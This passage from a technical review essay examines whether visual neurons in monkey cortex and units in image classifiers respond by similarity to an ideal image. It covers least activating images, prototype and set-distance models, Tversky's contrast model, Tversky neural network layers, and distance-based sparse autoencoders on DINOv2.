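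The content of the least activating images counts against the claim. The researchers simulated a simple cell, a V1 neuron that applies a cutoff to a weighted sum of pixels. As expected, its least activating images had the preferred orientation with the light and dark bands shifted. For the real V1 neurons, the least activating images also differed in other properties, so they were not simply reversed copies of the preferred pattern.

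With pixel distance, it is hard to explain responses below the baseline as meaning only that an image is farther from the ideal than a grey screen is. If grey counts as zero and every image has length L, grey is at distance L from the ideal. An image at angle θ from the ideal is at distance 2L sin(θ/2), which is less than L only when θ is below 60°. Neurons with a high baseline have responses centred near it, so about half of all images would have to lie within 60° of the ideal, but unrelated patterns are usually much closer to 90° apart.

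DreamSim offers a more plausible distance. For each V4 neuron, the researchers gave 200,000 computer-generated scenes two coordinates, their similarity to the most activating image M and to the least activating image L. They then fitted

response ≈ α s(x, M) − β s(x, L) + c,

where s is the similarity and α, β and c are fitted numbers. For non-sparse neurons, this formula explained 23% of the variation in the twins' predictions on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced both M and L. Replacing only L also made the fit significantly worse. For sparse neurons, the formula explained 13%, and replacing L made little difference.

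In sparse neurons, a low response thus seems to mean little more than the absence of the preferred feature, as the distance claim predicts. In non-sparse neurons it seems to mean something more, because resemblance to L adds information that resemblance to M does not supply. However, the distance claim allows the response to fall along any decreasing curve, while the formula allows only a straight line, so similarity to L might partly compensate for a curve that the formula leaves out. Fitting a flexible curve to the similarity to M first, and then adding L, would show whether it does.

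The researchers say that responses vary approximately linearly along the axis between the two features, and that this two-dimensional space approximates V4 responses well. That seems too strong. The twins' predictions contain no recording noise, so noise can't account for the 77% that the formula misses. Some upward trend from L to M is also almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose L for having the lowest response and M for having the highest. Any neuron that responds similarly to similar images would show this trend.

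### Describing both ends in words

*Letting the neural code speak* tests low responses in another way, using twins built from the same recordings. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that handles text and images, wrote detailed captions for each neuron's 15 most activating photographs and, if the neuron was non-sparse, for its 15 least activating ones. It then summarised what each set had in common, using only the captions. One V4 neuron's summary described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

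Next, the image generator Imagen 4.0 made new pictures from the summaries. A program rotated, resized and shifted each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. As a control, the program did the same with random photographs. The table shows the share of neurons for which at least one picture reached the top or bottom 5%, or 1%, of the twin's responses to natural images.

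| Summary | 5%: summary | 5%: random | 1%: summary | 1%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting feature | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing feature | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting feature | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing feature | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

In V4, random photographs did far worse than pictures made from the summary. If low responses only meant that the preferred feature was missing, most random photographs should have done about as well. Suppression results may have been weaker in V1 because small differences in orientation and spacing are hard to put into words, though this did not prevent good results for V1's exciting features.

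The high percentages are for each neuron's best picture, not a typical one. Predictions from the same twins were used to select the original photographs and score the new pictures, so an error in a twin could affect both steps and go unnoticed. The monkeys never saw the generated pictures. Because the pictures were generated only to produce the two extremes, the results don't show whether a picture with half of the exciting feature would produce a middling response.

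### Low responses in classifiers

A ReLU neuron's output can't go below zero, but researchers can inspect the weighted sum of its inputs before the ReLU. In a deep layer of a ReLU network, those inputs are earlier activations, so they are usually zero or positive. The image with the lowest sum therefore contains the features with negative weights and lacks those with positive weights, rather than being a negative copy of the image with the highest sum.

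Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 for fur and −3 for sky. The table shows its total and its output after the ReLU with two different biases.

| Image | Total, bias 1 | Output, bias 1 | Total, bias −1 | Output, bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fur and sky | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Sky | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

With a bias of 1, the neuron resembles a cortical neuron with a raised baseline. Its output is 1 for an image without fur or sky, and adding sky lowers this to 0. With a bias of −1, the output is 0 for both images, which alone would suggest that the neuron ignores sky. The totals show that it doesn't, since they are −1 without sky and −4 with it. An image that contains both features also shows this, because sky removes the response to fur.

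Ordinary classifier neurons can therefore have both an exciting and a suppressing feature. The V4 twins compute weighted sums of a classifier's activations, so they show that such a combination can be coherent. But the researchers fitted those weights to monkey neurons, and a neuron trained to classify photographs might behave differently. For example, it could have negative weights for sky, printed text and wheels. Its lowest totals would then come from several unrelated kinds of image, as the highest activations of a polysemantic neuron do.

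A ReLU neuron's negative totals also matter less than firing below baseline does in cortex. When a neuron in the brain is suppressed, other neurons can receive a weaker signal, but the later layers of a classifier receive zero whether the total is −1 or −4. Images that give the neuron a negative total don't change its weights during training, because small changes to the weights leave the output at zero. A pattern among the lowest totals could be a by-product of what the neuron learned from other images, with no effect on the network's answers.

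Some existing results for classifiers provide only indirect evidence about low activations. In Oikarinen and Weng's experiment, the half of the images that activated a channel least accounted for 23% of its impact, and for 45% in the first layer. Setting an activation to zero changes nothing if it is already zero, so this impact must come from channels that were weakly active somewhere in the image. The Machine Interpretability Score uses a unit's least activating photographs but combines them with the most activating ones, so a high score doesn't show that the low end has a feature of its own. Ranking photographs by the output after a ReLU also leaves those tied at zero in no meaningful order.

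The method from the cortical study would work as a direct test. Researchers could collect the photographs with the lowest totals for each unit and check whether they resemble one another more than random photographs do. They could then check whether similarity to those photographs helps predict the totals of new images after accounting for similarity to the most activating photographs.

### Whether two anchors still define a distance

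A defender of the distance claim could reply that two anchor images, M and L, still define a distance, though only along the line between them. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* itself describes firing rates as reflecting relative distance to the most and least activating stimuli. Whether the reply works depends on how one measures similarity.

With ordinary distances, suppose the response is the squared distance from L minus the squared distance from M. The terms in |x|² cancel, leaving

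|x − L|² − |x − M|² = 2x·(M − L) + |L|² − |M|².

The two-anchor formula is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it has no peak. If L is at 0 on a line and M is at 10, an image at 12 gets a higher response than M. If the response depended on distance from M, images at 8 and 12 would get equal responses. The formula is an axis code like the one Chang and Tsao found in face cells, and the cortical researchers make the same comparison. Their data can't show whether responses would keep rising beyond M, because M is by definition the image with the highest response in the set.

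DreamSim similarity gives the reply more support. Because it is a cosine, we can treat every image's representation as having length 1. The two-anchor formula then becomes

α x·M − β x·L + c = x·(αM − βL) + c.

When the lengths are equal, this weighted sum satisfies the distance claim exactly, but its ideal stimulus lies in the direction of αM − βL and is neither M nor L.

For example, let M be (1, 0), L be (0, 1), α and β both be 1, and c be 0. The response to M is 1, but the ideal is (0.71, −0.71), with a response of 1.41. The ideal is less similar to M than M itself is, but it produces a higher response because it points partly away from L. The point (0, −1) produces the same response as M, although it is at right angles to M.

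This ideal may not correspond to any real image. If it doesn't, activation maximisation can't produce a picture of it, and the picture it does produce will lead people to overlook L.

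## Similarity measures that go beyond distance from one point

A neuron that doesn't respond to distance from a single ideal image might still respond to similarity to a whole set of equally good images, to a few separate prototypes, or to a list of features where a missing feature reduces similarity by a different amount than an extra one. These measures can fit responses that a single ideal can't, but they have more adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the neuron responds to similarity.

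### Distance to a set

The complex cells in V1 described earlier tolerate shifts of an edge's light and dark sides, so each has many best images. If M is the set of best images, the obvious repair is to measure the distance from an image x to the nearest member of M,

d(x, M) = min d(x, m) over all images m in M,

and to claim that the response falls steadily as this distance grows. The ideal no longer has to be unique, but the other premises of the distance claim still apply.

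The idealised complex cell from earlier, with a response of r = √(p² + q²) to two patterns of strengths p and q, satisfies the revised claim exactly. If the patterns are at right angles to each other in image space and every image has length 1, the best images are those that contain these two patterns and nothing else. They form a circle, and the squared distance from any image to the nearest point on the circle is d² = 2 − 2r. The response is therefore

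r = 1 − d²/2,

the same formula as for a weighted sum and a single template, with a circle in place of the template. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart, but both lie on the circle.

To map M for a real neuron, researchers have often searched for a limited number of images that strongly activate it, using a search that also rewards differences between the images. The resulting map has gaps, and blending two of the images may not fill them. For example, a striped pattern and its negative both maximally activate a complex cell, but their average is plain grey, which does not.

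In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) learned a continuous family of images instead. They used a model that predicts a neuron's response to any image. A second, small network takes a pixel's coordinates and a number z between 0 and 2π, and outputs the pixel's brightness. Running it on every pixel with the same z produces one image. As z increases from 0 to 2π, the image changes gradually and returns to where it started.

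Training adjusts the small network to raise a score with two parts. The first is the neuron's average response to the images, as a share of its response to its best single image. The second rises when images with nearby values of z look similar and images with distant values look different. All the images have the same length, so the family can't vary only in contrast. If a neuron tolerates a shift of its stripes, the family shows stripes in every position. If it tolerates no change, varied images would lower its response too much, so the images come out the same, as they did for simulated simple cells.

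The researchers first tried the method on 36 simulated neurons of six types, for which they knew the true sets of best images. The learned images activated these neurons almost as strongly as possible and closely matched the true sets. They then applied the method to a model of 458 V1 neurons from two macaques, keeping the 100 neurons that the model predicted best. They grouped these neurons by whether images learned for one, once shifted, rotated, resized or sheared, also activated another. Two large groups matched the classic simple and complex cells. Three smaller groups preferred more complicated patterns. One of these groups responded to checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes in the pattern.

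A second model with a different design supported the result. On average, the images learned from the first model activated the second model's version of the same neuron 89% as strongly as the second model's own images did. But the monkeys never saw the learned images, and Bashiri and colleagues can't rule out that recording errors produced some of the groups. The method also looked only for one-dimensional loops of images, so it can't fully describe a neuron that tolerates changes in both size and position, which would need a surface.

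This is fairly good evidence that some neurons have a set of equally good images. But the researchers studied only responses near the maximum, so their results don't show how responses fall off with distance from that set. Wang and Ponce's results in classifiers don't rule out the revised claim. The two found that responses fall off unevenly around high-layer units' peaks, and part of that unevenness could arise because they measured from one point on a ridge of images that excite the unit almost equally. Measuring from the nearest point on the ridge would show how large that part is.

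### Several separate prototypes

The set of best images may also consist of isolated points. Suppose a neuron has K prototypes, and prototype tₖ contributes a bump with height hₖ and width sₖ:

bₖ(x) = hₖ exp(−d(x, tₖ)² / sₖ²).

The response could be the highest of these bumps or their sum. If all the bumps have the same height and width, the highest bump depends only on the distance to the nearest prototype. Adding the bumps can give a different result when the prototypes are close together. The table shows the response for two prototypes whose bumps have height and width 1.

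| Rule and spacing | Response at a prototype | Response halfway between |
|---|---|---|
| Highest bump, prototypes 1 apart | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Sum of bumps, prototypes 1 apart | 1.37 | 1.56 |
| Highest bump, prototypes 4 apart | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Sum of bumps, prototypes 4 apart | 1.00 | 0.04 |

When the two prototypes are close together, the sum is highest at a point between them, so activation maximisation would return a blend. Under both rules, a blend scores much lower than either prototype if the prototypes are far apart.

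Bashiri and colleagues built their simulated complex cells in a similar way, by taking the highest response among several striped filters. The evidence that units in classifiers have several peaks is indirect. Wang and Ponce inferred separate peaks from their searches, and Nguyen and colleagues found that red, yellow and green peppers all activated one output neuron. Neither result shows whether a model with a few peaks would predict a unit's responses to new photographs.

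A photograph with two preferred features would help distinguish this account from a weighted sum. If the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts computes a weighted sum, its response is highest for a photograph with both. If it instead has one prototype with only a cat and another with only a car, the photograph with both is some distance from each, so the highest-bump rule gives a lower response.

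The account is informative only if the number of prototypes is small. If every photograph in an experiment can be a prototype, as in the original radial basis networks, the sum can match any set of responses exactly. When each image is described by n numbers, K prototypes require K(n + 2) adjustable values. Extra prototypes are justified only if they improve predictions for images that were not used in the fit.

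### Tversky's case against distance

In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Tversky (1977) argued that distance from any number of reference points is the wrong model of how people judge similarity. His objections concern three properties that every metric must have.

A metric puts every object at distance zero from itself, so all objects should be equally similar to themselves. But when people judge whether two stimuli are the same, they recognise some identical pairs more often than others. A metric is also symmetric, whereas people say that an ellipse is like a circle rather than that a circle is like an ellipse. Finally, a metric satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two points can't be longer than a detour through a third. Tversky's counterexample, from the politics of the 1970s, was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours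 and Cuba is similar to Russia because they are allies, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

He considered the objection to symmetry the strongest. The triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two objects is never longer than a detour through a third, is hard to refute with similarity ratings. Ratings give little more than the order of similarities, and adding a constant to every distance between different objects can make the inequality hold without changing that order.

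In Tversky's alternative, people compare lists of features. If A and B are the sets of features of objects a and b, the contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ f(A∩B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A∩B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky derived this formula from five assumptions about how people order similarities. One is that similarity rises with each added common feature and falls with each added difference. For example, the block letter E should be more similar to F than to I, because E shares more strokes with F.

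Suppose an input and a prototype share two features, the input has one more, and the prototype has none of its own. Let every feature count as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The similarity of the input to the prototype is

2 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.5,

and the similarity of the prototype to the input is

2 − 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.

The two directions differ because α and β differ. Similarity is symmetric if α equals β or if the two objects are equally prominent. The contrast model also includes some distances as special cases. With θ = 0 and α = β = 1, the formula gives minus the number of mismatched features, and that number is an ordinary distance.

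Tversky and his colleagues tested for the predicted asymmetry in similarity ratings and in errors. They gave two groups of 77 students the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders and asked how similar the first country was to the second. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first, as in "Poland is similar to the USSR". In another experiment, 32 people judged whether two block letters, shown for about a thousandth of a second, were identical. One letter was a fixed standard. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was part of the other letter. Both results fit α > β, meaning that people give more weight to extra features in the item they are judging than to those in the standard.

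The features people list for objects also predicted similarity ratings to some extent. One group rated how similar 12 vehicles were to each other, and another group listed each vehicle's features. Rated similarity correlated at 0.68 with the number of features two vehicles shared and at −0.36 with the number that only one of them had.

### What the contrast model implies for one neuron

Asymmetry can't be seen in one neuron's responses, because the neuron's prototype is fixed and only the image varies. The contrast model does make a different prediction for a single neuron. Let X be the features of the image and T those of the prototype, and suppose that f adds up over features. Then f(X∩T) = f(T) − f(T − X), and the similarity becomes

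S(x, t) = θ f(T) − (θ + β) f(T − X) − α f(X − T).

The response is a maximum, θ f(T), minus an asymmetric distance. With the weights from the example, each missing feature lowers the response by 1.2 and each extra feature lowers it by 0.5. An ordinary count of mismatches would weight both equally.

Tversky's model is therefore closer to the distance claim than his criticism of metrics suggests. An image with exactly the prototype's features gets the highest response, and the response falls steadily with the asymmetric distance from it. To test the model on a classifier neuron, researchers could remove a relevant object from a photograph, add an irrelevant one of equal prominence, and compare how much each change lowers the response. The V4 neurons with one suppressing feature fit the model only loosely, because they fire less for one particular feature, whereas in the model every extra feature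 lowers the response in proportion to its prominence.

### Tversky similarity inside a network

Standard training improves a network through many small adjustments, which don't work if a feature is either in a set or not. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) avoids this problem by representing each feature as a list of numbers, fₖ, as long as the input. An input x contains the feature if x·fₖ is positive, and the value of x·fₖ is how much of the feature it contains. For each feature that the input and the prototype share, the layer combines their two amounts, for example by multiplying them. For each feature that only one of them has, it uses that one's amount. The layer learns the features, the prototypes and the three weights θ, α and β. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2026.

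For example, let the two features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that an input's coordinates are the amounts of each feature. The prototype (1, −1) contains only the first feature, and the input (2, 1) contains both. The shared feature contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and the input's extra feature contributes 1, so with the earlier weights the similarity is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the similarity to 3, while the prototype has a similarity of only 1 to itself.

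Unlike Tversky's original model, this version has no best match, and its response can grow without limit, as in a weighted sum. Using the smaller of the two amounts and penalising any excess would stop the growth. Doumbouya and colleagues tried both options in other experiments, but in the image classifiers they multiplied the two amounts and did not penalise excess.

With those settings, a Tversky layer is also close to two ordinary layers. The positive amounts of the features are the outputs of ReLU neurons without biases, and for a fixed prototype, the terms with θ and α form a weighted sum of those outputs. Only the β term, which subtracts a fixed amount for each feature that the input lacks, has no counterpart in the ordinary layers.

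The resemblance explains why one Tversky layer can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One weighted sum can't do this, but a network with a hidden layer can. A Tversky layer doesn't always learn XOR in training, however. In more than 11,000 runs, it succeeded 53% of the time with the best pair of settings for shared and distinctive features, and 23% of the time with the pair used in the image classifiers.

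Doumbouya and colleagues also reinterpret ordinary layers as comparing inputs to prototypes, with the weights as prototypes and the weighted sum as the similarity. This changes only the wording, as long as "similarity" means the weighted sum. By that measure, the input closest to a prototype isn't guaranteed to be the most similar to it unless all inputs have the same length.

### Results on birds and digits

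Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 with a Tversky layer and trained it to name the species in NABirds, a collection of bird photographs. The table gives the network's accuracy with the Tversky layer and with an ordinary last layer.

| Earlier layers of ResNet-50 | Tversky layer | Ordinary layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, then fixed | 44.9% | 36.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet, then trained further on birds | 83.7% | 83.6% |
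| Trained on birds from random weights | 65.7% | 61.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 24.7% is relative, from 36.0 to 44.9. The advantage almost disappeared in the condition with the highest accuracy, where the earlier layers could also adapt to birds.

The gain with fixed earlier layers is weak evidence for Tversky's theory of similarity, because the Tversky layer had about 459,000 more adjustable values than the layer it was compared with (224 features of 2,048 numbers each). The Tversky layer closely resembles a hidden layer followed by a weighted sum, so an ordinary hidden layer with 224 ReLU neurons would have been a fairer comparison.

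The ordinary layer may also have been poorly trained. In the same test on MNIST digits, it reached only 57.4% accuracy and the Tversky layer reached 62.3%, while a weighted sum of raw pixels usually reaches around 90%. Both kinds of layer used the same training settings, which may have suited neither.

Doumbouya and colleagues reply to the concern about size with experiments on GPT-2, a language model. One version with Tversky layers had 34.8% fewer parameters than the original and a 7.5% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. But they picked the best result from dozens of Tversky configurations and compared it with a single ordinary configuration. A Python library, Verskyt, reimplements the layers, but nobody seems to have independently replicated the bird result.

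The paper's visualisations come from training the network to learn each prototype as an image rather than as a list of activations. The image passes through the earlier layers like any other input, and the output of those layers acts as the prototype. In a small network for MNIST, the Tversky prototypes showed recognisable pen strokes, while the corresponding images for an ordinary last layer looked like textures. The prototype for 7 had both the serif at the upper left and the bar through the middle that only some people draw.

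This comparison isn't quite fair to the ordinary layer. Its images passed through two extra layers before use, which could make them harder to read, and the researchers judged the pictures themselves rather than asking others. The 7 also combines strokes that rarely occur together, so it resembles an optimised image more than a typical digit. Because the method changes how the network learns, it can't show what a neuron in an already trained classifier compares images with.

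### Sparse autoencoders that use distance

Some researchers look for prototypes by adding new units to a trained network instead of replacing its layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to reconstruct the activations h of an existing layer. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as

ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …,

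where each Dᵢ is a stored list of activations. Training reduces the error of the reconstruction while keeping z sparse. Researchers hope that each entry of z, called a latent, will respond to one concept even if the layer's own neurons are polysemantic.

In a standard sparse autoencoder, each latent applies a ReLU to a weighted sum, so it is active on one side of a flat plane. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, point out that such a latent can't isolate a concept that no flat plane separates from the others. For example, one concept's activations might form a cluster that lies directly between two other clusters. They designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which latent i stores a prototype Wᵢ:

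z = sparsemax(−λ d), with dᵢ = |h − Wᵢ|².

The number λ controls how strongly the latents are concentrated on the nearest prototypes. Sparsemax replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list that has no negative entries and adds up to 1. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 2, and λ is 1, the latents are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

Hindupur and colleagues first tested SpaDE on artificial clusters in two dimensions. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. On a concept that no straight line could separate from the rest, SpaDE's best latent scored 1, while the standard latents never scored above about 0.5.

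The researchers then used activations from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, for photographs in ten ImageNet classes. When each method had 200 latents, SpaDE's were the most specific to a single class, and one of its latents scored 1 for each of a few classes, including French horns and petrol pumps. But ten very different classes are an easy test for prototypes, and the researchers say they studied only concepts that exclude one another. They also warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised.

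SpaDE's formula contains a distance, but its latents don't satisfy the distance claim. Sparsemax ignores any amount that all the entries share, so the input's length cancels, as it did earlier when a layer chose the nearest of several templates. The encoder is therefore equivalent to

z = sparsemax(2λ Wᵢ·h − λ|Wᵢ|²).

SpaDE computes a weighted sum with a particular bias for each latent, and the latents then compete. Suppose two prototypes lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and λ is 1. The second latent's response is 1 for an input at 2, and also for an input at 50. A latent can therefore respond strongly to an input far from its prototype, as long as the other prototypes are clearly farther away. The competition and the biases might explain SpaDE's better scores, even if distance itself plays no role. Comparing SpaDE with a sparse autoencoder that combines sparsemax with freely learned biases would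 help test this.

### Mixtures of archetypes

A standard sparse autoencoder sets no upper limit on a concept's contribution. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the resulting reconstructions as lying in an unbounded cone. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead propose that DINOv2's activations are bounded mixtures of landmarks, or archetypes.

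DINOv2 divides an image into patches and computes a list of activations, called a token, for each one. In the proposal, archetypes come in groups, such as animals, colours and textures. Each active group contributes an average of its archetypes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and the token is the sum of these averages:

h = Σ over groups g of (Σ over archetypes j in g of zⱼaⱼ).

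For example, let the archetypes be rabbit (2, 0) and cat (0, 2) among animals, and brown (1, 1) and white (−1, 1) among colours. A token that is 80% rabbit, 20% cat, half brown and half white is (1.6, 0.4) + (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.4). The idea builds on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory that a concept is a convex region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member.

Under this proposal, a weighted sum over a bounded mixture is highest at an archetype, so a neuron has a best input without bell-shaped tuning. But its response doesn't determine the input's distance from that archetype. For example, if a neuron's response is 5 for rabbits, 2 for cats and 0 for snakes, an equal mixture of rabbit and cat gives 3.5, and so does a mixture of 70% rabbit and 30% snake.

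Fel and colleagues support the proposal by pointing to how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the layer adds up these averages, which matches the formula. But the value vectors are computed from the current image, so these "archetypes" change from one image to the next. The result also applies to any network with attention, trained or untrained, and it leaves out the other operations that shape a token, such as the ReLU-like layers between attention layers.

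The experiments are suggestive at best, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary. About ten archetypes per image reconstructed all the tokens in an image as accurately as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents. The comparison favours the archetypes because they can adapt to each image, while the autoencoder uses a single dictionary for all images.

In another test, straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie. Paths that hopped between neighbouring tokens stayed close to it, but they do so by construction. The straight-line result counts against the simplest version of the proposal, in which the region is a sum of convex regions. Such a sum is also convex, so a straight line between two points in it should never leave it. A version in which different tokens use different groups could still fit, because the combined region might have gaps.

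Fel and colleagues also prove that a layer's activations generally don't determine its archetypes. The example shows part of the reason. Adding (1, 0) to both animals and subtracting it from both colours produces the same tokens, because the weights in each group add up to 1. To recover the groups, researchers would need further information, such as the attention weights.

Fel and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries had to be weighted averages of real activations. Some of its latents, which they call "Elsewhere" concepts, were active across the image except on a particular object. These latents were among the DINOv2 features most useful for classification. A patch of grass could activate one because there was a rabbit next to it, so the patch's similarity to an ideal patch would not explain the response.

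### Comparing the measures

In the table, n is the number of values that describe one image or token. A single ideal has n adjustable values, and the curve that turns distance into a response adds more.

| Measure | Adjustable values | Prediction that one ideal doesn't make | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a set | More than 7,500 weights in the network that draws the images | Images far apart can all get the top response | Models of 100 V1 neurons |
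| Several prototypes | K(n + 2) | A blend of two good images can score lower than both | Classifier units, but only for separate peaks |
| Contrast model | n per prototype, n per shared feature and three weights | Missing and extra features cost different amounts | Human judgements and newly built layers |
| SpaDE | n per prototype, n per dictionary entry and one shared λ | Adding a rival prototype can lower the response | New units trained on DINOv2 activations |
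| Archetypes | n per archetype, plus mixing weights for each token | A mixture gets the average of its archetypes' responses | DINOv2 tokens, not single neurons |

The predictions for SpaDE and the archetypes are about a new latent or a weighted sum of tokens, while the rest are about a neuron's response to an image. The table's last prediction also assumes a plain weighted sum, because a ReLU would change the average whenever some archetypes give negative totals.

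Similarity to several prototypes has the most direct support in ordinary classifiers, since Wang and Ponce studied trained units, as did Nguyen and colleagues. Distance to a set has the best evidence from individual neurons, but those neurons are in models of visual cortex. Tversky layers and SpaDE show that networks can use these measures when researchers build them in, but not whether ordinary training produces them.

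A fair test on an existing classifier would fit each measure to the same unit's responses and compare predictions for new images. It would need to cover the whole range of responses, because several of these measures give similar predictions near a peak. It would also need to include a weighted sum and a small ordinary network for comparison, each with about as many parameters as the similarity measures. Otherwise, a set of prototypes could predict best merely because it can fit more shapes.
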